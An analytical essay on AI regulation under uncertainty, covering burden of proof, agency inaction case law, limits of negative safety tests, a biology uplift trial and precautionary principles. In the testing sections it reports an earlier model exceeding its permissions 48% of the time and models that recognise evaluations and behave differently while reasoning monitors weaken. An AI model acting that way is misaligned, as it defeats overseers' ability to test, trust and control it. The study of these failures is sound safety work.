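In practice, the two sides will also argue about how demanding a measure is. SB 1047 would have made developers write and follow safety plans without dictating most of the contents. Its supporters could present that as modest, while members of Congress who opposed the bill warned that it would damage American competitiveness. It helps to judge each part of a bill separately, so that a duty to publish a plan does not need the same proof as a power to block a release.

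With *M* included and permanence counted on both sides, the compromise is more defensible than a single standard, whether high or low. It still depends on estimates of *F* and *M*, which officials may know no better than they know *p*.

### The evidence that reaches regulators

Public comment is one formal way for a government with the burden of proof to get evidence. American agencies generally have to invite comments on a proposed rule and consider them before issuing a final one. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026), a University of Washington study, used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information.

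Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of the firms they often represent, so industry may submit some of its formal evidence through them.

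About 16% of the research works that businesses cited were their own, compared with 40% for universities. Tran and colleagues had expected businesses to rely more on their own work, as an earlier study of the food industry had found. Their discussion still describes businesses as the group that most often refers to its own research, which these figures contradict. When businesses did cite their own research, 64% of the citations were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed. Preprints were common in every group, though, and made up 42% of all research citations.

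Tran and colleagues conclude that the low citation counts conflict deeply with industry's own calls for evidence-based policymaking. The counts do look awkward, but the usual burden of proof could explain them. People who want a new rule have to provide the evidence, while a company content with the present rules doesn't need to prove anything. Tran and colleagues cannot test this explanation because they did not record which policies each comment supported. They also did not assess the content of the websites that businesses mostly cited, some of which may hold serious technical reports.

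Tran and colleagues did not measure how much any of this evidence influences regulators, which is also uncertain. They cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that when agencies referred to comments, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time.

### What the law requires of an agency that declines to act

American law gives agencies a lot of room to wait, especially on enforcement. In the leading case, *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution in Oklahoma and Texas had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against lethal injections because it had never approved the drugs for that use. The agency refused, and the prisoners sued and lost. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review such refusals, partly because it thought an agency has to balance many factors that it understands better than judges do.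 According to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency’s Discretion*, a court may still step in if Congress has set meaningful limits on the agency's choice, and perhaps also if the agency deliberately adopts a policy of non-enforcement so extreme that it abdicates its responsibilities.

Declining to write a rule can be harder to defend, as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found when it lost *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007) in the Supreme Court. The Clean Air Act required EPA to regulate a pollutant from new vehicles if, in its judgement, the pollutant contributed to air pollution that might "reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". Campaigners petitioned it to regulate four greenhouse gases. EPA replied that it lacked the authority, and that even with the authority, it would be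 unwise to act while the link between the gases and rising temperatures was not unequivocally established. The agency was asking for something close to conclusive proof, when the law required only something close to reasonable grounds for concern.

The Court ruled against EPA by five votes to four. The agency could decline to regulate if it found that the gases did not contribute to climate change, or if it reasonably explained why it could not or would not decide the question. Pointing to some remaining uncertainty was not enough. If the uncertainty was so profound that EPA could not form a reasoned judgement, it had to say so. EPA had also cited voluntary programmes and the President's negotiations with other countries, but the Court said these had nothing to do with whether the gases contributed to climate change.

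The Court sent the question back to EPA without ordering it to regulate, and EPA did not find that the gases endangered the public until December 2009. The Trump administration has since moved to revoke that finding.

Scalia (2007), in dissent, objected that the majority would let an agency delay a judgement only because of profound scientific uncertainty. He was willing to assume that an agency must decide at once if it has no reasonable basis for waiting, but he found nothing in the statute or earlier cases to justify rejecting all of EPA's policy reasons.

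Sunstein and Vermeule would also allow agencies more freedom than the majority's wording suggests. In their view, unless Congress has indicated otherwise, an agency may wait because it is short of staff or money, has more important problems to address, or thinks the timing is wrong. But it may not miss a deadline that Congress has set, use delay to get around a statutory requirement, or abdicate its basic duty to carry out the law.

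Deadlines are the easiest of these limits to check. The Congressional Research Service's *A Primer on the Reviewability of Agency Delay and Enforcement Discretion* treats a missed deadline separately from a decision to delay enforcement. Circumvention is much harder to prove, because an agency that keeps putting off a question never formally refuses to answer it.

These cases suggest that if Congress merely allowed an agency to restrict dangerous AI models, a decision to wait would be hard to challenge. The agency would have to explain why the evidence fell short if Congress instead required it to restrict models that it reasonably expected to endanger the public, and let people petition for a decision.

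### "Not warranted" and "warranted but precluded"

The Endangered Species Act already works much like this. Anyone can petition the Fish and Wildlife Service to list a species as endangered or threatened. The Service first decides, within 90 days if practicable, whether the petition has enough information for a reasonable person to think that listing may be warranted. This standard is low because passing it leads only to a full review. If the petition passes, the Service must make a finding within twelve months of receiving it, using the best scientific and commercial data available. The Service can't delay the finding just because the data have gaps.

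A finding of "not warranted" means that the species does not meet the legal test on present evidence. It closes the petition, though anyone with new evidence can file another, and a court can review the reasons. "Warranted but precluded" means that the species meets the test but the Service has more urgent listings to deal with first. The Service must then show that it is making good progress on those listings, monitor the waiting species, and make a new finding every twelve months.

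Under the Act, an agency short of specialists would have to admit that it lacked the capacity to act, and could not blame weak evidence. Most decisions not to intervene in AI yet are less candid. The admission would also show Congress that more money would help, which a finding of weak evidence would not.

The weakness is that a precluded species can wait for years without the Act's main protections. The Service found in December 2020 that listing the monarch butterfly was warranted but precluded, and did not propose to list it until December 2024. Waiting also does not always end in a listing. The Service made the same finding for the greater sage-grouse in 2010, but decided in 2015 that listing was no longer warranted, citing conservation work done in the meantime.

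An AI agency could adopt both labels without much trouble, but it would need a much shorter review cycle. The best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so an agency that reviewed its finding once a year could miss all of the time available to make policy.

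## What a finding of no danger can and cannot show

An agency that reviewed its finding every few months would spend much of its time on negative results, meaning tests in which specialists looked for a danger in a model and did not find it. Such a result is evidence of safety only to the extent that the test would have revealed the danger if it existed. Someone who glances round a small office can be sure it has no filing cabinet, but the glance is almost no evidence that nobody has dropped a contact lens on the carpet.

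Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, reports that around half of research papers wrongly take a non-significant result, one that chance could easily have produced, to show that there was no effect.

### How much a negative result rules out

Suppose testers give a model 60 attempts at a dangerous task and it fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^60. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence only that the model succeeds less than about one time in twenty. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit at roughly 3/*n* after *n* independent trials with no events. A malicious user who can keep trying may not mind a low success rate, because at 5% per attempt the chance of succeeding within 14 attempts is better than even.

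The testers would need about 3,000 failures and no successes to bring the limit down to one in a thousand. The attempts also have to be independent. Sixty rewordings of one question are closer to a single trial than to sixty, because the model may fail them all for the same reason.

A recent result shows why the number of trials matters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it has permission to do. An earlier model, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. This is a large improvement, but 0% of 60 cases would be consistent with a true rate as high as 5%, while 0% of 3,000 would be consistent with a rate of at most 0.1%.

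When researchers compare two groups, the equivalent question is about statistical power, the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, point out that a study with 80% power still misses a real effect one time in five. They re-examined 15 "null results" from a project that repeated cancer biology experiments. The project had counted 11 of them as successfully replicated because neither the original study nor the repeat found a significant effect. Pawel and colleagues checked whether both studies in each pair could exclude any effect larger than a generous margin. Only 4 of the 15 pairs could, and the other 11 pairs were inconclusive.

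The remedy is to decide before the study what the smallest effect that would matter is, and then check whether the results rule out an effect that large. For an AI risk, the choice of that threshold can't be left to statisticians, because it depends on how much extra harm the public should tolerate.

Officials' conclusions after a test should also depend on what they believed before it. Suppose that 20% of new models have a dangerous capability, and that a test wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 models with a good test and a poor one.

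| Out of 1,000 models | Test catches 70% of dangerous models | Test catches 30% of dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, flagged | 140 | 60 |
| Dangerous, cleared | 60 | 140 |
| Harmless, flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Harmless, cleared | 760 | 760 |
| Chance that a cleared model is dangerous | 60 in 820, about 7% | 140 in 900, about 16% |
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 140 in 180, about 78% | 60 in 100, or 60% |

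Specialists found no danger in either test. But a ministry that acts on "reasonable grounds for concern", taken earlier as a one-in-ten chance, would have to act after the poor test and could wait after the good one.

The same calculation can be done with odds. Before the test, the odds that a model is harmless are 4 to 1. A negative result multiplies them by the Bayes factor, which is how much more likely that result is from a harmless model than from a dangerous one. The factor is 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, for the good test and 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4, for the poor one. Halsey cites a convention under which 3 is moderate evidence and 10 is strong. To reach 10, a test with this false-alarm rate would have to catch more than 90% of dangerous models. Running the poor test again would help only if the second run could catch dangerous models that the first had missed.

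A positive result from even the poor test raises the probability of danger from 20% to 60%. A direct demonstration can settle the matter, because a single working attack proves that a model can build one, while a failed attempt proves only that it did not do so that time. OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework, the first of its models to reach that level. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), the model found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system during expert-led testing, and built working attacks on them.

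### Why tests miss dangerous models

The catch rates in the table are invented. Real catch rates are very hard to estimate because testers would need a collection of models they already knew to be dangerous. There are good reasons to think the real rates are often low.

A test can miss a danger because of weak elicitation, meaning that testers fail to get a model to show what it can do. A model that refuses a question gets the same score as one that doesn't know the answer. Anthropic reported in its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, the testing report released with the model in September 2026, that refusals tended to lower the scores on some of its biological tests. It therefore took several scores from an earlier version without the usual safeguards. That version still occasionally refused or underperformed, but Anthropic did not think this significantly affected its conclusions.

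Testers also have much less time than users. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the biosecurity group received OpenAI's model on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. Its final report followed on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model to the public on the 17th. Users then have months to learn what the model can do and to build tools around it. A negative result also covers only the configuration the testers had. SecureBio found that an early version, with its external filters off, rarely refused requests on one misuse benchmark. OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all. Every version with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so a team that tested only those would have missed the problem.

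Some tests are easier than real use, and whether this makes a negative result less reliable depends on what is being tested. If a model cannot answer textbook questions about a dangerous subject, it probably can't help with real work in that subject, so failure on an easy capability test is reassuring. Passing an easy test of whether safeguards hold, or whether a model stays within its instructions, is less reassuring. Such a test might use a half-hearted attacker or a short, simple task, and the model could still fail against a more patient attacker or on a longer, harder task.

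Developers could once rule out danger because their models did poorly on easy capability tests. That changed in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. METR (2026), a group that tests AI models, concluded that most biology benchmarks could no longer rule out risk on their own. A high score does not prove that a model is dangerous in practice, but it means developers can no longer cite poor test results as evidence that the model is harmless.

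A test can show little further improvement once models get nearly everything right. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, so a more skilled successor could score no higher. SecureBio found mixed changes in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological capabilities and no distinct step up from earlier models. That finding is less reassuring if earlier models had already scored near the maximum on SecureBio's benchmarks.

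Developers have responded by relying more on people. In an outside review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR pointed out that Anthropic depends on evaluations that require a lot of human work. In one, five biologists with doctorates each spent 16 hours on a difficult design problem, working with specialists in using AI. An exercise like this can show a lot about how a model fails, but it is too small to rule out much. Five failures in five independent attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of 45%.

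The most awkward problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Bengio and colleagues warned that this was making pre-release testing harder, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview with the chair of their review. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use internally, although the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. Testers can sometimes spot it by reading a model's written reasoning, but according to InfoQ, OpenAI reported that this kind of monitoring had become substantially less effective with GPT-6 Astra.

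Tests that are too short or use poorly chosen questions can miss the abilities of any model, harmless or not. If models can recognize tests, the ones this hides most could be those that behave badly only when they detect no sign of being checked. Tests might catch almost none of those models, and more tests of the same kind would not raise the catch rate.

### A trial that found no significant effect

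The best public evidence on biological risk comes from an uplift trial, which compares what people achieve with and without AI. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt, without being taught how, five tasks that together model the work of making a virus. The AI models had their safety filters off, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

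The researchers' preregistered main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with AI cutting novices' chances of success by about three-quarters, or with AI multiplying them by about 2.6.

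The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. With about 75 people per group, they would then have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

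Before the results were known, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The trial did rule out a difference that large, which is 15 percentage points, because a 95% interval based on the published counts reaches only about 7 points in AI's favour. It did not rule out the predicted ratio of 2.25, which is inside the interval for the ratio. The result can reassure an official who wants to know whether the AI of mid-2025 could turn a typical novice into a competent laboratory worker, but not one who worries that a very rare success had become twice as likely.

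The other results lean towards a small benefit. More people in the AI group succeeded at four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. After the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that success on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. People in the AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish. Hong and colleagues describe this as a modest performance benefit.

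Medicine has the same problem with "negative" trials. *Bayesian probabilistic statements for communicating clinical trial results* covers 113 non-significant outcomes reported as ratios. For 23 of them, the probability that the new treatment was better than the alternative still exceeded 90%.

The laboratory trial's result surprised most of the experts and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk, according to METR, one of whose researchers worked on the trial. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasts of biological risk converged into a notably narrower range after the forecasters saw the result. They also saw one another's forecasts, so the trial may not explain all of the narrowing.

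*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), published the same month, found that AI did help novices with biology problems that they could solve at a computer. Access to AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) and raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies are compatible because answering questions is different from working at a bench. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Neither kind of study can therefore substitute for the other.

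### How far the result applies to later models

The trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 arrived partway through. The results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session, and developers had released newer models by then. Hong and colleagues warn that their findings may not be a suitable estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a later analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the trial participants' conversations with the AI models. The analysts found that the models had often given wrong advice and had responded badly to poorly written questions. Some people had read the trial as proof that laboratory work depends on manual skill that no chatbot can teach, but the models' mistakes are another possible explanation. The analysts also found that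 2026 models no longer make several of the most consequential mistakes, so a new trial could find a larger effect, though better advice might still leave novices stuck on the practical work.

The organisers also supplied a working laboratory and materials, which made the task easier than it would be for someone starting from nothing. But participants could not get help from other people or use AI outside the sessions, so in that respect the task was harder than in real life. Many also did not get the most out of the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis.

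New trials could keep the evidence current, but they are slow and expensive. This trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it ran. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, with quicker tests of each model in between. The proposal assumes that a developer can tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, and METR accepts that it doesn't work for releases that can't be reversed, such as open-weight models.

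The trial is decent support for a decision in late 2025 not to restrict models over the help they could give novices, but weak support for the same decision in December 2026. It is not evidence about trained scientists, because the researchers did not test them.

### "Not found" and "ruled out" in developers' reports

A developer that finds no danger can say so after almost any test. To rule a danger out, it has to state how large a danger it means and show that its tests would have detected one of that size. Few recent reports do both.

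Anthropic's wording has changed as its models have improved. In 2025, it was one of the companies that could not rule out that their models could help with weapons. A summary of its *System card* (2025) records this for Claude Opus 4. In the September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic assessed two chemical and biological thresholds. A model passes the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. Anthropic wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes this threshold, and treated Mythos 5.1 as though it did.

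The higher threshold concerns whether a model could replace the scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic determined that Mythos 5.1 does not cross it, citing weaknesses its testers had seen rather than a lack of alarming results. These included poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Observed weaknesses are the better evidence, provided that more skilled users could not work around them. But the margin seems to be shrinking. When Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5 in June, it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

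To check such a judgement, readers need to know which result would have reversed it. In November the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that the next model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher biological threshold, but complained that nobody could tell what score would have counted as crossing it. In one exercise, no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. If Anthropic had said beforehand that a 5 would count as crossing the threshold, readers could see how far below it the reports fell.

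Mowshowitz also disagreed with the company's finding on AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic had cleared Mythos 5.1 on the grounds that it saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress attributable to AI, and that the model was not close to replacing its researchers. Just before Mowshowitz wrote, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and potentially by as much as 3. If the two measures are comparable, METR's estimate cannot rule out a doubling, though it does not measure how close the model was to replacing researchers.

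OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has separate sets of evaluations for "High" and "Critical" biological capabilities, so a statement that a model is below the threshold means little unless it specifies which threshold. A minister who cites any of these reports as proof that a model is safe is usually claiming more than the developer did.

### When nobody has reported an incident

Years of use without a recorded disaster are limited evidence for waiting, because serious incidents can go unnoticed or undisclosed. Suppose that 20 serious incidents happen in a year, that companies notice one in ten, and that they disclose one in ten of those they notice. Each incident then has a 1% chance of becoming public, and there is an 82% chance that the public record for the year is empty.

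If the law made companies disclose nine in ten of the incidents they notice, the chance of an empty record would fall to 15%. An empty record would then be real evidence that incidents are rare, but still far from conclusive, because companies cannot report incidents they have not noticed, and people who misuse a model have strong reasons to hide it.

Known incidents also lead to better tests. OpenAI based its test of whether models exceed their permission partly on what it calls the Hugging Face incident, and that test found the 48% rate in the earlier model. Developers cannot learn from an incident that another company does not report, so a lack of reports can also lower the catch rate of everyone's tests.

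A short record without failures cannot rule out a high failure rate, even if reporting is complete. Challenger's nine successful launches were compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 28%.

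## Precautionary rules

When tests and track records cannot rule out a danger, a government has to decide what to do while the danger is still unproven. The precautionary principle is the best-known family of rules for such decisions. It emerged in German law in the 1970s, and the European Union later wrote it into the Maastricht Treaty. It has no universally accepted definition, and according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2015), the versions differ mainly in how much uncertainty justifies action. They also differ in what they require of a government that would rather wait.

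### Uncertainty as an excuse

Under Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, states facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

Principle 15 rules out only one argument for waiting, that full scientific certainty is lacking. A government can still wait because a measure costs too much or would not work, and probably also because the evidence is weak rather than merely incomplete. Casper and colleagues quote members of Congress who opposed California's SB 1047 on the grounds that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. That objection goes further than pointing to a lack of full certainty, and Principle 15 does not clearly exclude it.

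Sunstein considers such weak rules trivial because everyone already complies with them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* replies that opponents of regulation have often relied on the absence of irrefutable proof, as the EPA nearly did over greenhouse gases. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Steel treats the Rio idea as a "meta" principle. It excludes any decision rule that scientific uncertainty can paralyse, such as a cost-benefit test that requires reliable probabilities, but it does not choose between policies.

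### Waiting with published reasons

Under the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), precaution becomes relevant when a preliminary scientific evaluation finds "reasonable grounds for concern" but cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. Whether to act is then an "eminently political" decision, and doing nothing can be legitimate. Officials can also respond without restricting anyone, for instance by funding research or warning the public.

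A government that waits has to consider what might happen if it does nothing, and be as open as possible about its decision to wait for more data. It should not justify inaction by pointing out that nobody has proved cause and effect or calculated the probability of harm. It should also take account of minority views held by credible scientists.

The European Commission's guidance sets more requirements for governments that act than for those that wait. Measures must be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, must not aim at zero risk, and must treat comparable cases alike. Officials must compare the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, although health takes priority over economic considerations. They may keep a measure only while the science is inconclusive and the risk is still too high to impose on society, and they must review it as the science develops. The guidance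 does not require them to review a decision to wait.

### Article 5.7 and provisional inaction

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules have the same imbalance. Under the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, a country normally needs adequate scientific evidence to maintain a restriction. Article 5.7 makes an exception when the evidence is insufficient. In a dispute over Japanese rules on agricultural products, the WTO's Appellate Body identified four requirements, all of which a country must meet:

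1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The country bases its measure on the pertinent information available.
3. It seeks the additional information needed for a more objective assessment of the risk.
4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable period.

What counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances, including how hard the missing information is to get. The European Commission adds that governments should not be able to blame tight budgets or political priorities for excessive delays in getting results.

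There is a good case for applying the last two requirements to provisional inaction too. A government that provisionally restricts a product has admitted that it doesn't know enough, and so has one that provisionally leaves the product alone. Either could be wrong, and the evidence may stay insufficient if nobody has to collect it.

The duty need only apply to not-yet decisions, where a body has already examined a specific risk and announced that the evidence falls short. There are far fewer of these than the thousands of possible risks that governments leave alone and could not all research. In trade law, restrictions do warrant particular suspicion, because countries can use them to protect their own producers.

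NTIA's 2024 decision on open weights would meet the first two requirements reasonably well, and CAISI's tests partly met the third. The fourth is harder to meet because a proper review would need published thresholds.

### Putting the burden on the developer

In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at the Wingspread conference in the United States and wrote a stronger version of the precautionary principle. It calls for precautionary measures when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established some of the causal links. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

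When a precautionary rule requires producers to prove the absence of danger before sale, waiting keeps a product off the market, as it already does in Europe for medicines, pesticides and food additives. The authorities can require the same proof for other products case by case, but EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary, says they cannot require it for all products.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a developer required to prove safety would only have to meet a set standard of proof, so it rejects the objection that the rule would halt all progress because nobody can prove absolute safety. It also describes Arcuri's argument that who bears the burden of proof affects how much anyone learns. A company that must show its product is safe has a reason to study it, while one that can sell it until someone proves harm may prefer not to know. Arcuri would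 divide the burden so that those who want regulation offer some evidence of serious harm and developers supply information about the product. This seems to suit AI better than placing the whole burden on one side, because developers hold so much of the evidence.

### The least bad worst case

Some philosophers have formalized precaution as maximin, a decision rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule, this is far too cautious. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first, even if the 5 is only 1% likely.

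Stephen Gardiner therefore proposed in 2006 that the rule should apply only under four conditions, which he adapted from the philosopher John Rawls:

1. Decision-makers cannot know the probabilities, or their estimates are extremely insecure.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
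4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. The fourth condition excludes far-fetched disasters, and the philosopher Hopster observes that everyone working on the precautionary principle seems to accept this restriction.

Steel objects that the conditions make the decision too easy. If a precaution reliably prevents catastrophe with little downside, most other decision rules recommend it too, and real policy usually involves harder trade-offs. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues against Gardiner that a variety of safety practices in navigation matches our intuitions about precaution better than his single rule does.

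Worst-case reasoning does not always favour intervention, either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Hansson's example of a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it but would harm animals that drink the water. Scientists disagree about whether the lake needs the treatment to survive, would recover without it, or would die even with it. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the worst case is −17 with treatment and −12 without it.

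| | Treatment works | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies regardless | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Maximin favors doing nothing, because the worst outcome of doing nothing is a dead lake, while the worst outcome of treatment is a dead lake and poisoned animals. Minimax regret favors the treatment, because treating minimizes how far the decision could fall short of the best choice in hindsight. Philosophers have proposed each rule as the correct reading of precaution, so an official could cite a cautious rule to justify either waiting or acting.

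### The argument from ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) reserve precaution for risks of ruin, meaning losses from which no recovery is possible, such as human extinction. They argue that anyone proposing an activity with a suspected risk of ruin must show with near-certainty that it is safe.

Taleb and colleagues' main argument is that small risks of ruin add up when they are repeated. If each exposure has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, the chance of ruin after *n* exposures is 1 − (0.9999)^*n*. That is about 10% after 1,000 exposures and 63% after 10,000, and it keeps rising towards certainty. Each exposure looks reasonable by itself, but the same reasoning also justifies the next one. They add that ruin is permanent, so its harm is effectively infinite and no finite benefit can outweigh it.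 A government also cannot wait for experience to prove the risk, because the proof would come only when ruin occurred.

Most risks fall outside the rule. Taleb and colleagues would leave small-scale nuclear power to cost-benefit analysis, because scientists understand its dangers fairly well and the damage stays local. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, which can spread and crossbreed with wild plants. By the same reasoning, AI-written phishing emails would call for ordinary risk management. A pathogen made with AI help could spread around the world, but that alone does not show that it could cause ruin in their sense.

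The repetition argument assumes that the risk per exposure does not fall quickly. If each exposure were half as dangerous as the one before, the total chance would never exceed 2 in 10,000. The argument is therefore strong when the same gamble is repeated, but weaker when a technology's makers learn to control it. It is unclear which case AI fits, because safeguards may improve while the models also become more capable.

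Treating any chance of ruin as infinitely bad causes a different problem. Withholding a model also carries some tiny chance of ruin, because the model might have helped to stop a pandemic, so the calculation cannot rank withholding against releasing. Taleb and colleagues offer a partial answer: remove the source of a danger rather than add new interventions with unforeseen effects of their own. This favours withholding a dangerous model over releasing it and building defences, but it is a rule of thumb about complex systems that the mathematics of ruin does not prove.

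### Does precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein makes a broader version of this objection against a strong principle that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. A regulator who delays a medicine may protect some patients from side effects while others die of the disease. Since both approval and delay carry a possible risk, the principle forbids both.

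Sunstein's two objections together form what Steel calls the dilemma objection, that weak versions of precaution are trivial and strong ones are incoherent. Steel shows that some popular replies fail. Requiring a minimum amount of evidence before the principle applies doesn't help if the harms of the precaution also meet that minimum. Another reply is to consider only the danger at hand, such as infection when a surgeon prescribes antibiotics, but this ignores resistant bacteria, which is the kind of neglect critics object to.

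Steel's reply depends on proportionality, which he divides into consistency and efficiency. Consistency requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires choosing the least costly precaution that passes the consistency test.

The rule "if releasing a model might possibly cause mass death, forbid the release" fails the consistency test, because forbidding the release might also possibly cause mass death, perhaps by delaying a vaccine. Replacing "might possibly" with "according to some scientific evidence, would" can fix this. If experiments show that the model helps people make pathogens, and nobody has similar evidence that a delay would kill, the revised rule recommends a delay without also forbidding it. Efficiency then requires officials to look for a less burdensome measure that gives the same protection. Steel would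 choose the least demanding standard of evidence that gives a consistent answer, so officials cannot keep raising the standard until the rule always favors waiting to intervene.

This answers the paralysis objection, at least in principle. In practice, the result depends on how hard people have looked for evidence on each side. Restrictions will pass the test easily if a regulator funds research only into a model's dangers, but will struggle to pass if a developer funds research only into its benefits.

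Alan Randall's version of the precautionary principle, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, allows a remedy on weaker evidence if the remedy is likely to produce more evidence. On that view, a duty to test or report should come well before a restriction. Casper and colleagues reach the same conclusion.

### When nobody trusts the probabilities

Gardiner and Taleb treat not knowing the odds as a reason for caution. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think that not knowing the odds of AI causing human extinction is a reason for governments not to impose burdensome policies, such as restricting the release of open models.

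Some researchers argue that a forecaster can justify a probability only with past cases, a model or personal judgement. Insurers use past cases, but nothing resembling extinction by AI has ever happened. Scientists can estimate asteroid risk with a physical model and data on thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable model of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median for forecasting specialists was 0.38%. Among the AI experts, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%.

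Track records cannot show which forecasters to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that they never give a probability below 1%. With one standard scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster was worse than a perfect one.

They also argue on political grounds that a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons, and that it should not rely on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, those who want restrictions must defend the estimates.

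Taleb and colleagues would accept much of the doubt but treat it as a reason for precaution. Being less sure of a forecast means taking a wider range of outcomes seriously, including worse ones. If outcomes follow a bell curve and ruin lies four standard deviations below the expected result, the chance of ruin is about 1 in 32,000. If the true spread is twice as wide, ruin is only two standard deviations away and its chance is about 1 in 44. This is why they say that people who distrust climate models should want more precaution.

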